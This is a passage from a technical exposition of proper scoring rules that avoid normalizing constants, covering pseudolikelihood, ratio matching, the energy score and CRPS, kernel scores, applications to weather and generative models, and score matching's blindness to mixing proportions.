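| Quadratic | 0.194 | −0.101 | −0.103 |
| Spherical | −0.217 | −0.319 | −0.320 |

EMOS scores slightly better than model averaging under all five rules, and both score far better than the raw ensemble. In Ehm and Gneiting's experience, local and nonlocal rules have generally given comparable results.

This is a fairly easy test, however, because the two leading methods produce similar densities from the same model runs. The rules are most likely to disagree about densities that are grossly too narrow or too wide, and neither method produces those. The differences between the two methods are also small and are reported without margins of error.

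The rules can differ greatly in how severely they penalize the raw ensemble. When five runs nearly agree, the baseline density is very narrow, and the Hyvärinen loss can become very large because it includes the squared error divided by the square of the variance. A few such cases probably account for much of the 11,400. The flat function from the previous section scores 0 under both the Hyvärinen and log-cosh rules, so it would beat the raw ensemble under either.

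### Discrete outcomes

A forecast over discrete outcomes has no derivatives, so Dawid and colleagues define locality with a graph. The evaluator links certain pairs of outcomes, and S(x, Q) may depend on the forecast only through the probabilities of x and the outcomes linked to x. A set of outcomes that are all linked to one another is a clique.

We can build a rule by scoring the forecast on each clique and adding the scores. If the outcome is in the clique, we rescale the forecast probabilities there to sum to one and apply any proper scoring rule to them. Otherwise, the clique's score is zero. Z cancels because the rescaling uses only ratios between probabilities. The total is proper because reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss within each clique, and the forecast doesn't affect which cliques contain the outcome.

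Dawid and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the neighbourhoods are small enough relative to the whole space, every smooth proper local rule is a multiple of the log score plus a homogeneous rule that splits into a sum over cliques. The individual terms need not be proper.

An example with three outcomes, where 1 and 2 are linked and 3 stands alone, shows why the neighbourhoods must be small. The Brier score for the event "3 happens" is local on this graph, because it can be computed from q(3) if 3 occurs and from q(1) + q(2) if it doesn't. This score is proper but needs normalized probabilities, and it is not the sum of a multiple of the log score and a homogeneous local rule.

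Strict propriety requires strictly proper rules on the cliques, positive probability for every outcome, and a connected graph. The first two conditions ensure that an optimal forecast has the right probability ratio for any two linked outcomes. In a connected graph, a chain of links joins any two outcomes, and the ratios along it determine their relative probability. If the graph is in separate pieces, the score doesn't depend on how the forecast divides probability between them. Even on a connected graph, the odds between two distant groups of outcomes may have very little effect on the score.

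A researcher can estimate the number of fish in a lake by repeatedly catching one at random, tagging it and putting it back. The number of times each fish is caught roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, equal to the number of catches divided by the number of fish. Fish that are never caught don't appear in the data, so the observed counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution restricted to positive values, whose normalizing constant depends on θ.

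Dawid and colleagues link each count to the next one but leave out the link between 0 and 1. The ratio between the probabilities of y + 1 and y is θ/(y + 1), which doesn't involve the constant. One choice of rule gives

θ̃ = (c − f₁)/n,

where c is the number of catches, f₁ is the number of fish caught exactly once and n is the number of different fish caught. Suppose 100 catches produce 80 different fish, of which 65 appear once, 11 twice, 3 three times and 1 four times. Then θ̃ = 35/80, and the estimated population is 100/θ̃, or about 229. Maximum likelihood needs a numerical solution and gives about 215. The local rule ignores the probability of a zero count, and the researcher relies on the Poisson assumption to fill it in.

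### Pseudolikelihood and ratio matching

Many discrete forecasts concern a list of variables, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image. A natural graph links two configurations if they differ in only one variable. Each clique then fixes all the variables except one, and the rescaled forecast is the conditional distribution of that variable given the others.

If x is a configuration of k binary variables and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same configuration with variable i flipped, the conditional probability of the observed value is

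q(xᵢ | the rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(x) − E(x⁽ⁱ⁾))).

Applying the log score to each of these conditional forecasts gives Julian Besag's pseudolikelihood, which dates from 1975:

S(x, Q) = −Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | the rest).

Applying the Brier score gives ratio matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2007:

S(x, Q) = Σᵢ (1 − q(xᵢ | the rest))².

Hyvärinen's original formula was more complicated, but Dawid and colleagues showed that it reduces to this one. For the 28 by 28 image mentioned earlier, either rule needs 785 evaluations of the energy, one for the image and one for each version with a single pixel flipped, instead of a sum over 2⁷⁸⁴ configurations. If each variable interacts with only a few others, most of the energy cancels in each comparison, which reduces the computation further.

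Both rules are strictly proper when every configuration has positive probability, so fitting a model with pseudolikelihood typically recovers the true parameters from enough independent observations of the whole list. Dawid and colleagues note that this argument does not cover a single observation of an ever longer list, such as one very large image, which is more relevant in many applications.

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether it will rain in two neighbouring towns, A and B, and assigns weights of 6 to both dry, 2 to both wet, 1 to rain only in A and 1 to rain only in B. If it rains in both, the conditional probability of rain in A given rain in B is 2/(2 + 1), as is that of rain in B given rain in A. The pseudolikelihood score is therefore −2 ln(2/3), or 0.81. Unlike the log score, it doesn't require the total weight, which is 10.

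| Outcome | Weight | Log score | Pseudolikelihood | Ratio matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dry | 6 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Both wet | 2 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Rain in one town only | 1 each | 2.30 | 3.04 | 1.18 |

If these weights are correct, each town has a 0.3 chance of rain. A second forecaster gives the right chance for each town but treats the towns as independent. That forecaster's excess expected loss is 0.13 nats under the log score and 0.27 under pseudolikelihood, exactly twice as much before rounding. Pseudolikelihood counts the missing connection once when predicting A from B and again when predicting B from A. Both scores are in nats, but they measure different things.

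With a single yes-or-no outcome, the ratio of the two weights determines both probabilities. If "yes" has r times the weight of "no", its probability is r/(1 + r). Pseudolikelihood is here the ordinary log score, and ratio matching is the Brier score. The normalizing constant becomes a problem again only if "yes" and "no" each cover a huge number of configurations, because computing either weight then requires a large sum.

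### One formula for several methods

The continuous and discrete constructions resemble each other closely. Nagai and Yano (2026), in *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, derive both from one formula. It takes a linear operator L, which turns the density into another function or a list of functions, and a concave function h. With r(x) = Lq(x)/q(x), the score is

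S(x, Q) = h(r(x)) + L\*[h′(r)](x) − h′(r(x)) · r(x).

Here L\* is the adjoint of L, which means that ∫ V · Lf dx = ∫ f L\*V dx. If L is the derivative, integration by parts gives L\* = −d/dx.

Multiplying q by a constant multiplies Lq by the same constant, so r doesn't change. To see why the rule is proper, write r_P and r_Q for the ratios computed from the truth and the forecast. The definition of L\* turns the expected score into

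S(P, Q) = E_P[h(r_Q) + h′(r_Q) · (r_P − r_Q)].

This is the average height at r_P of the tangent to h at r_Q. Since h is concave, this average is never less than the average of h(r_P), which is the score of the honest forecast. If h is strictly concave and r determines the distribution, the rule is strictly proper.

| Method | What L does to the density | Ratio r | Concave function h |
|---|---|---|---|
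| Score matching | Takes the gradient | Log-density gradient | −½\|r\|² |
| Ratio matching | Evaluates it after each single flip | q(x⁽ⁱ⁾)/q(x) | Σ rᵢ/(4 + 4rᵢ) |
| Pseudolikelihood | Sums over one variable at a time | 1/q(xᵢ \| the rest) | Σ ln rᵢ |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | Multiplies its total integral by a noise density n | n(x)/q(x) | (1 + νr) ln(1 + νr) − νr ln(νr) |
| Maximum likelihood | Takes its total integral | 1/q(x) | ln r |

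The ratio-matching entry gives half the score defined above, and ν is a positive constant that sets the weight of the noise.

The last two rows show that homogeneity alone doesn't make a rule easy to compute. Their operators integrate over the whole space, so computing r requires computing Z. Noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a classifier to separate data from artificial noise, avoids this integration by fitting ln Z as an extra parameter.

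### When these methods match maximum likelihood

Avoiding the constant can make an estimate less accurate. Maximum likelihood sets the average derivative of ln q with respect to each parameter to zero, while methods that avoid the constant do the same with the derivatives of S. Nagai and Yano show that, when the model is correct, the two estimates have the same large-sample variance if and only if the derivatives of S at the true parameters are an invertible linear transformation of the derivatives of ln q.

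Nagai and Yano express this through Stein operators, which turn functions of the outcome into functions whose average under the model is zero. Each scoring rule in their family produces a Stein operator, and applying that operator to the derivatives of ln q gives the derivatives of S.

For a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance v, the derivative of the Hyvärinen score with respect to v is −x²/v³ + 1/v². Multiplying it by −v/2 gives the derivative of ln q, so the condition holds. This agrees with Hyvärinen's finding that the two methods give identical estimates for normal models.

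The logistic distribution is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal. If only its centre θ is unknown, the derivative of ln q with respect to θ is t = tanh((x − θ)/2), while that of the Hyvärinen score is −t(1 − t²). For observations far from θ, the first levels off but the second returns to zero, so these observations have almost no effect on the score matching estimate. Score matching needs about 1.43 times as many observations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy.

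A different h can remove this loss. Nagai and Yano use the shape of the density to construct an h that makes the estimate of the centre efficient whenever the energy is smooth and strictly convex. In d dimensions the resulting score is E(x − θ) − d, so minimizing it gives the maximum likelihood estimate. But moving a density doesn't change its normalizing constant, so maximum likelihood could already estimate the centre without the constant.

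Nagai and Yano also study pseudolikelihood for the Boltzmann machine, whose normalizing constant does change with the parameters. A Boltzmann machine is a distribution over binary variables with one parameter for each variable and one for each pair. They prove that, in large samples, pseudolikelihood is as efficient as maximum likelihood for machines with up to three variables. This is unsurprising with two variables, because the three parameters can reproduce any positive distribution over the four outcomes, and both methods match the observed frequencies. The three-variable result is more surprising, because the model has six parameters for seven free probabilities and so can't match every distribution.

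## The energy score and other rules computed from samples

Some rules avoid the normalizing constant by not using the forecast density at all. They compare the outcome with random draws from the forecast, so they work for any model that can generate samples, including simulators whose density nobody can write down. The best known is the energy score:

S(x, Q) = E|Y − x|^β − ½ E|Y − Y′|^β.

Here Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast Q, the bars denote straight-line distance, and β is a number between 0 and 2, usually 1. The average of |Y|^β under Q must be finite.

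The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. Alone, it would reward overconfidence, because a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on one central point. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which is exactly enough that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting their actual uncertainty.

Researchers have sometimes left out the second term. In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine three ways of fitting random simulations of how a driver follows the car in front. The first averages the squared errors of the individual runs. Its expected value is the sum of the squared error of the mean trajectory, the variance of the simulation and the variance of real driving, so the fit improves as the simulated variance shrinks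 to zero. The second scores only the average of the runs, which contains no information about their spread. The third keeps only the run closest to the real trajectory, and its best-fitting parameters change with the number of runs. In a Gaussian example with K time steps and a very large number of runs, it overstates the standard deviation by a factor of √(1 + 2/K).

Zhou and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood when the density is available and the energy score when it isn't. On repeated drives by 11 drivers, models fitted with the energy score predicted held-out trajectories better than those fitted with the other simulation-based methods. The fitted models still gave ranges that were too narrow and missed persistent disturbances, so even the best available model under a proper rule may be wrong.

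### The CRPS

In one dimension with β = 1, the energy score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is easiest to understand through thresholds. For any threshold z, the forecast gives a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z. Let o(z) be 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The Brier score for this yes-or-no forecast is (F(z) − o(z))².

The distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. E|Y − x| therefore adds up, over all thresholds, the chance that the threshold separates a draw from the outcome, which is F + o − 2Fo. In the same way, ½E|Y − Y′| adds up F(1 − F). Subtracting the second from the first leaves F² − 2Fo + o, which is (F − o)² because o² = o. So

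S(x, Q) = ∫ (F(z) − o(z))² dz.

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, and it is proper because each Brier score is proper. Its divergence is the integral of the squared difference between the true and forecast cumulative distributions, which is zero only if the two are the same. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. It has the same units as the outcome.

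The argument extends to several dimensions because the length of a vector is proportional to the average length of its projections onto lines in all directions. With β = 1, the energy score is therefore proportional to the average CRPS of the forecast's projections onto those lines. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, two distributions with the same projection onto every line are identical, so the score is strictly proper.

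For other values of β below 2, Waghmare and Ziegel express the divergence as a weighted squared difference between the Fourier transforms of the two distributions. Every frequency except zero has positive weight, so again only the true distribution has zero divergence. But at β = 2, the score reduces to the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) notes that the rule is then proper but not strictly proper, since any forecast with the right mean does equally well.

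### Kernel scores and maximum mean discrepancy

The energy score belongs to a larger family called kernel scores. We replace the distance with another measure of dissimilarity h:

S(x, Q) = E h(Y, x) − ½ E h(Y, Y′).

This score is proper if h is conditionally negative definite, meaning that Σ aᵢaⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0 for any points xᵢ and any numbers aᵢ that add up to zero. If h(x, x) = 0 for every outcome x as well, each outcome can be given a position in some space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, so that h is the squared distance between positions. The calculation for β = 2 then applies in that space, and the score is the squared distance from the outcome's position to the average position of the forecast's draws.

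In machine learning, the distance between the average positions of two distributions is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Statisticians originally used it to test whether two samples came from the same distribution. A kernel score is, up to a constant factor, the squared MMD between the forecast and a distribution that puts all its probability on the outcome. The score is strictly proper if no two distributions share an average position.

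A common alternative to distance is 1 − exp(−γ|x − y|²), based on the Gaussian kernel. It levels off for distant points, so one extreme outcome can't dominate an average score. But the evaluator has to choose γ, and two forecasts that both miss by much more than the length 1/√γ get almost the same score. The energy score has no such length to choose. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the energy scores are the only kernel scores that stay the same under shifts and rotations and are multiplied by a constant when the units change.

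This applies only when all the coordinates change together. If one coordinate is a pressure in pascals and another is a temperature in degrees, pressure will dominate every distance. The evaluator has to put the coordinates on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the ranking of imperfect forecasts.

### Estimating the score from draws

With m independent draws Y₁, …, Yₘ, an unbiased estimate of the energy score with β = 1 is

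Ŝ = (1/m) Σᵢ |Yᵢ − x| − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ |Yᵢ − Yⱼ|,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. Suppose the draws are 1, 2 and 6 and the outcome is 3. The distances to the outcome are 2, 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The distances between draws are 1, 4 and 5, with an average of 10/3. The estimate is 2 − 5/3, or 1/3.

Some authors divide the second sum by 2m² instead, which counts each draw's zero distance to itself. In the example, this gives 2 − 10/9, or 8/9, the exact CRPS of a forecast that assigns probability 1/3 to each of the values 1, 2 and 6. But if the draws represent a smooth distribution, the result is too high on average by E|Y − Y′|/(2m), which adds an extra penalty for spread.

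The bias matters most in training, where a program may take only a few draws per forecast. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1) and we choose the variance of a normal forecast by minimizing the biased version. The true variance is 1, but the minimizing variance is 1/7 with two draws per forecast, 0.68 with ten and 0.92 with fifty. *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (Bretherton, Bon and colleagues, 2026) uses the m² version to correct samples from an approximate posterior distribution, which describes what is known about a model's parameters after seeing the data. Such a correction needs enough draws to make the extra penalty negligible.

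Weather forecasters call the unbiased version the fair CRPS. In one dimension, it is the average distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval between two draws, taken over all pairs of draws. In the example, the outcome 3 is inside the intervals from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 6, and a distance of 1 outside the interval from 1 to 2, so the average is 1/3.

This makes it easy to see a weakness that Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, identified. If all but one of the draws equal the outcome, the remaining draw can be anywhere without changing the score, because every pair includes a draw at the outcome. Neural networks often train with low-precision numbers, which make exact ties more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" score, which is 95% the fair version and 5% the biased one. In the normal example, the best standard deviation is then about 5%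 too small with two draws and 2% too small with four.

### Getting samples from an unnormalized model

An evaluator who has only an energy function E(x) must draw samples before using the energy score. The usual method is a Markov chain, which starts at some point and moves in random steps that favour low energy. The steps use only gradients of E or differences between its values, so the normalizing constant Z cancels. If the chain runs for long enough, the points it visits follow the distribution exp(−E)/Z.

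In practice the energy score is computed from the draws of a chain that was stopped at some point, so a bad score may come from a bad energy function or from a chain that didn't run long enough. For example, if E has two separate regions of low energy, a chain that starts in one may never reach the other. A good score is also ambiguous, because a chain that starts at the present state of a system and stops early may produce draws close to the next state even if the energy function would eventually lead it elsewhere.

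A chain that has reached the right distribution can still distort the estimate, because its successive points are correlated and tend to be closer together than independent draws. If neighbouring draws from a normal forecast have a correlation of 0.9, the average distance between them is only 32% of the average for independent draws. This makes the second term too small and the score too high, as dividing by m² does. The evaluator can avoid this by taking each draw from a separate chain, but conditional forecasts then need a new set of chains for every context.

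Scoring the energy function and the chain together is appropriate when people will only use samples from the chain used in scoring. But the score may be a poor guide to the accuracy of relative probabilities read directly from E.

Sampling can reveal that a function has an infinite integral, a failure that the Hyvärinen score misses. A Markov chain that follows the flat function f(x) = 1 has no distribution to converge to, so it wanders further and further away, and the energy score gets worse the longer it runs. A short run might not show the problem.

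### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the forecaster quotes a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, which gives the CRPS divergence directly:

d = (√(2 + 2s²) − 1 − s)/√π.

| Variance quoted | Expected CRPS | Excess over the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0.798 | 0.234 |
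| 1/4 | 0.610 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 2.377 | 1.813 |

The CRPS penalizes stating four times the true variance twice as much as stating a quarter of it, while the log score and the Hyvärinen score both penalize the understatement more. Unlike the log score, the CRPS also limits the penalty for overconfidence. A forecaster who claims to be certain that the outcome will be 0 has an excess of only 0.234, the same as one who states a variance of 8.

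The factor of two follows from two properties of the CRPS. First, its divergence is symmetric, so forecasting N(0, 4) when the truth is N(0, 1) gives the same divergence as forecasting N(0, 1) when the truth is N(0, 4). Second, the CRPS has the units of the outcome, so if we rescale the second case by half, the truth becomes N(0, 1), the forecast becomes N(0, ¼), and the divergence halves. By the same reasoning, overstating the standard deviation by any factor k gives k times the divergence of understating it by the same factor.

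This reasoning applies to the energy score with β = 1 in any number of dimensions. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper rules with a symmetric divergence. The log score's divergence is not symmetric and does not depend on the units.

The same asymmetry appears in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (Yan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which studies state estimation, where a program infers something like a vehicle's position from noisy measurements and reports its own uncertainty. Yan and colleagues simulated two-dimensional normal forecasts whose covariance was the true covariance multiplied by ρ, with 5,000 runs for each ρ and 500 draws for each energy score. The energy score penalized overstated uncertainty more than understated uncertainty, while log loss did the reverse. They relied on simulation because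 they had no formula for the expected score, but the scaling argument shows that the penalty for multiplying the covariance by ρ is exactly √ρ times the penalty for dividing it by ρ.

They use the disagreement to diagnose faulty estimators. Their method first tests whether the errors are centred on zero. If they aren't, it subtracts the average error, widens and narrows the reported covariance, and measures how each score changes. In simulations of six situations, including overconfident, underconfident and biased estimators, the diagnosis was correct 80% to 100% of the time.

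### Wrong correlations

The energy score is strictly proper in several dimensions, so a forecast with the wrong correlations has a worse expected score than the true distribution, but the difference can be very small. Suppose two quantities each follow N(0, 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows the excess loss for several normal forecasts. The honest forecast has an expected energy score of 0.843.

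| Mistake in the forecast | Excess energy score | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Correlation 0 | 0.025 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Correlation −0.8 | 0.086 | 3.56 | 1.02 |
| Standard deviations doubled | 0.137 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviations halved | 0.068 | 1.61 | 0.06 |

A forecaster who treats the two quantities as independent raises the expected energy score by only 3%. Even reversing the sign of the correlation raises it less than doubling both standard deviations does. Under log loss, reversing the sign raises the expected loss more than five times as much as doubling the standard deviations.

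This is because a forecast with the right standard deviations but the wrong correlation still has exactly the right distribution when projected onto either axis. The error is largest in projections onto the diagonals, where the quantities rise together or move in opposite directions, and averaging over all directions reduces it. If the standard deviations are wrong, the forecast is wrong in every direction.

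A rule can still be useful for detecting a mistake even if the excess is small. An evaluator compares two forecasters on the same outcomes, and detection depends on the average difference between their scores relative to how much that difference varies. If the scores are always close together, a small average difference may still stand out from the noise. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2013 study by Pinson and Tastu for the conclusion that the energy score discriminates poorly between forecasts with different correlations.

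Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to address this. It compares the differences between coordinates in the outcome with the differences that the forecast implies:

S(x, Q) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (|xᵢ − xⱼ|^p − E|Yᵢ − Yⱼ|^p)².

The weights wᵢⱼ let the evaluator emphasize certain pairs, such as neighbouring weather stations, and p is a positive number. The table uses p = 1 and counts the single pair once. The honest forecast then has an expected variogram score of 0.145, compared with 0.534 for the forecast that assumes independence.

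The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on differences between coordinates, so a forecast that is 10 too high in every coordinate gets the same score as the correct forecast. An evaluator therefore needs to use it alongside another rule. Zhou and colleagues use it to check how well their simulated trajectories reproduce dependence over time, which the energy score is less sensitive to.

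### Weather forecasting

Weather services issue forecasts as sets of simulated futures, called ensembles, and the CRPS is one of the standard scores for them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has also used it to train a neural network, AIFS-CRPS. The network takes the present state of the atmosphere and random noise, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step from its own prediction. Lang and colleagues trained one version with four forecasts per case and a higher-resolution version with two.

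An earlier ECMWF network learned by minimizing squared error, and its weather maps lost fine detail as it predicted further ahead. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it once for the storm that didn't happen and again for the one it missed, so a smooth map scores better on average when the storm's location is uncertain. The CRPS rewards spread between the forecasts, which lets each forecast contain a definite storm. Forecasts from AIFS-CRPS kept realistic detail, with no visible blurring after ten days.

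Lang and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from AIFS-CRPS with those from ECMWF's physics-based system, using forecasts from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS improved the scores for most variables above the surface by 5% to 20%. It did worse high in the atmosphere, where its training loss gave errors less weight. Its ensembles were also too spread out for some variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the starting conditions, which came from the physics-based system and included extra variation to correct that system's lack of spread.

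In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to train FGN, a later Google DeepMind model, on the fair CRPS with two draws per forecast. On weather from 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, an earlier DeepMind diffusion model, for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, by 6.5% on average. It also produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster. Its predictions of tropical cyclone paths three to five and a half days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's predictions made a day later.

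Alet and colleagues used the biased version of the CRPS for this comparison. FGN's 56 forecasts come from four separately trained networks, with exactly 14 from each, so they aren't independent draws and the usual correction doesn't apply. The bias is small with this many forecasts.

Both systems calculate the CRPS separately for each variable at each location and average the results. This average is a proper rule, but unlike the energy score of the whole weather map, it ignores correlations entirely. In the example with two quantities, all three forecasts with the wrong correlation would have an excess of zero. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that a separate model for each location could minimize the average while making every location independent of its neighbours.

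FGN nevertheless produces coherent maps, probably because of how it uses randomness. All 87 million numbers in a predicted state depend on the same 32 random numbers, so the network can't vary each location independently. Alet and colleagues speculate that this makes learning how the locations vary together the easiest way to get every location right. They say this intuition provides no guarantee.

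To check the result, they calculated the CRPS for quantities that depend on several locations or variables. The average temperature of a region, for example, varies more if its locations tend to be warm at the same time. FGN improved on GenCast by 8.7% for regional averages and 7.5% for regional maxima. For wind speed, which combines two separately predicted components, it improved by 4.8%. A simpler version, with one smaller network trained only on single steps, still did better than GenCast on almost everything.

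FGN represents dependence better than GenCast in the respects that Alet and colleagues tested. Some of its maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal grid, and Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few. One of the networks they trained produced unstable forecasts. They discovered this from how much its forecasts varied at different spatial scales, and replaced the network before the final test.

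### Images and text

*Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* applies the energy score to image generation. Its model builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece a continuous vector. Many other image generators choose each piece from a fixed list so that they can assign it a probability. The energy score avoids this restriction because the training loss needs only two draws per piece. The network produces a piece in a single pass, while a diffusion model needs several.

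Text is discrete, but a sample-based rule works there too if we use a suitable dissimilarity. Let h be 0 when two tokens are the same and 1 when they differ, a token being a word or part of a word. The kernel score is then half the Brier score for several categories, which is

Σ q(y)² − 2q(x) + 1,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and x is the token that actually came next. The sum is the chance that two independent draws match each other, and q(x) is the chance that one draw matches x. An unbiased estimate therefore takes two draws from the model, starts from 1, adds 1 if they match each other, and subtracts 1 for each draw that matches x. It doesn't need any of the model's probabilities.

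Scoring rules computed from samples are useful for language models that generate continuous vectors and then turn them into text, because the probability these models give to a particular token is hard to compute. Without it, they can't easily be evaluated by perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, which is the exponential of its average log loss. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proposes a replacement called BrierLM, which is built from the Brier score and estimated from samples. In a test on ordinary language models, for which both measures are available, BrierLM and log loss moved together closely during training.

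That agreement is encouraging, but it comes from conventional models at different sizes and stages of training, and such models tend to improve under any sensible measure as training goes on. It doesn't establish that the two measures would rank a conventional model and a continuous one in the same order. We can't check this directly because log loss isn't available for the continuous model.

The estimate also becomes less informative for longer passages. Two draws of a single common word will often match, but two draws of a whole sentence will almost never match each other or the actual sentence, so nearly every estimate is exactly 1, regardless of the model's quality. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) describes how earlier work on training language models with the Brier and spherical scores avoided the huge number of possible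 sentences by scoring one token at a time. The paper applies squared scoring of token identities to language flows, another kind of model that generates text through continuous vectors.

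## Why local rules barely register the odds between separated outcomes

Suppose a sensor reading is centred on −5 if a machine has failed and on +5 if it is running normally, with a standard deviation of 1 in either case. The true chance of failure is 20%. One forecaster gets both centres and spreads right but puts the chance of failure at 80%. Another gets the chance of failure right but places both centres 1 unit too high. The table shows the excess expected loss of each forecast.

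| Rule | Odds reversed | Both centres 1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Log score (nats) | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score for "failure" | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| CRPS | 3.2 | 0.18 |
| Hyvärinen score | 0.00001 | 0.50 |

The log score penalizes the reversed odds because the forecast density is four times too low near +5, where 80% of readings fall, and four times too high near −5. The average penalty is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or 0.83. The CRPS also penalizes them, because the forecast cumulative probability is wrong by 0.6 at nearly every threshold between the regimes. This adds 0.6² = 0.36 per unit over about 9 units.

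The Hyvärinen score agrees with the log score about the shifted centres but hardly penalizes the reversed odds. It would penalize a forecast with the right odds and both centres moved by 0.01 about five times as much as one that only reverses the odds. Yet someone deciding whether to send an engineer mostly needs to know the chance of failure.

### Where the two forecasts differ

The Hyvärinen score uses only derivatives of the log density, so we need to compare the log-density gradients. Let r(x) be the probability that the machine is running normally given a reading of x. For two regimes at ±5 with unit spread, the gradient is

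−x + 5(2r(x) − 1).

Near +5, r is almost 1 and the gradient is 5 − x. Near −5, r is almost 0 and the gradient is −5 − x. The odds affect the gradient only through r, which is 1/(1 + ¼e^(−10x)) for the truth and 1/(1 + 4e^(−10x)) for the forecast with reversed odds. The two gradients therefore differ by 6 at x = 0, by 0.25 at half a unit from zero and by 0.002 at one unit. At x = 5 they differ by about 10⁻²⁰, which is lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic.

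The gradients contain the odds. Between −5 and +5, the true log density rises by ln 4 and the forecast's falls by ln 4, so the area between the two gradient curves is 2 ln 4, or 2.77. But 98% of that area lies within half a unit of zero, where only about one reading in 300,000 falls. The divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the gradients, is therefore only 0.0000104, because the density of readings near zero is about 0.0000015.

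For regimes at ±μ, the same calculation gives roughly 0.56 μ exp(−μ²/2), which falls very quickly as the regimes move apart.

| Centres of the regimes | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess Hyvärinen score |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| ±3 | 0.83 | 0.018 |
| ±4 | 0.83 | 0.0007 |
| ±5 | 0.83 | 0.00001 |

A longer record helps little. With regimes at ±5, there is a 97% chance that none of 10,000 readings falls within half a unit of zero, and the two forecasts will then have almost identical average scores. A model fitted by score matching has the same problem. It can learn the shape of each regime, but the odds it assigns to them depend mostly on what the network happens to output in the gap between them.

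The Hyvärinen score does penalize omitting a regime entirely. A forecast of N(5, 1) has an excess of about 10, because the gradient is wrong by 10 at every reading near −5. But giving failure a probability of just one in a million reduces the excess to about 0.001, while the excess under the log score is still 2.3 nats.

*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as "completely blind" to the relative mass of two disconnected components. It suggests clustering the data, fitting a model to each cluster and weighting each model by the number of points in its cluster. This is reasonable for fitting, but it can't grade a forecaster's odds, because weights computed from the data replace the odds the forecaster stated.

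Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) studied the problem in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, using two normal components centred at ±μ with standard deviation σ. They also examined models with a component that the data lack. One such model put 99.9% of its probability on a component where essentially no data fell. Its Fisher divergence was only 0.0000016, though its excess log loss would be 6.9 nats.

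They prove that both kinds of error become undetectable as μ/σ² grows. That holds if σ is fixed, but in general the separation should be measured in standard deviations, as μ/σ. If μ and σ shrink in proportion, μ/σ² grows without limit while the components overlap as much as before.

### A shared zero

This is consistent with strict propriety, which guarantees that every wrong forecast has a positive excess, but not a large one. How small the excess can be for a given error in the odds depends on an inequality that the next section explains.

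The excess can also be exactly zero if the density is allowed to vanish. Ehm and Gneiting adapt an example from Peter Huber, with the density

α g(x) for x ≥ 0 and (1 − α) g(−x) for x < 0, where g(x) = x⁵e^(−x)/120.

A forecast density equal to αx⁵e⁻ˣ/120 for x > 0 and (1 − α)|x|⁵eˣ/120 for x < 0 has peaks at −5 and +5 and is zero at x = 0. The probability of a positive outcome is α. The gradient of the log density is 5/x − 1 for x > 0 and 5/x + 1 for x < 0, neither of which depends on α. A forecaster who says α = 0.8 therefore gets the same Hyvärinen score as one who says α = 0.2, whatever the outcome.

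Replacing the Hyvärinen score with the log-cosh score, or weighting the gradients, would make no difference here, because every homogeneous local rule on the line depends on the forecast only through derivatives of ln q, and these derivatives are the same for every α.

Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* that strict propriety requires the possible outcomes to form one connected region, as the derivation of the Hyvärinen score assumed. If the outcomes form separate regions, the divergence between two different densities can be zero. A single point of zero density is enough to separate outcomes on a line, but not in higher dimensions, where a path can go around it.

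### The discrete version

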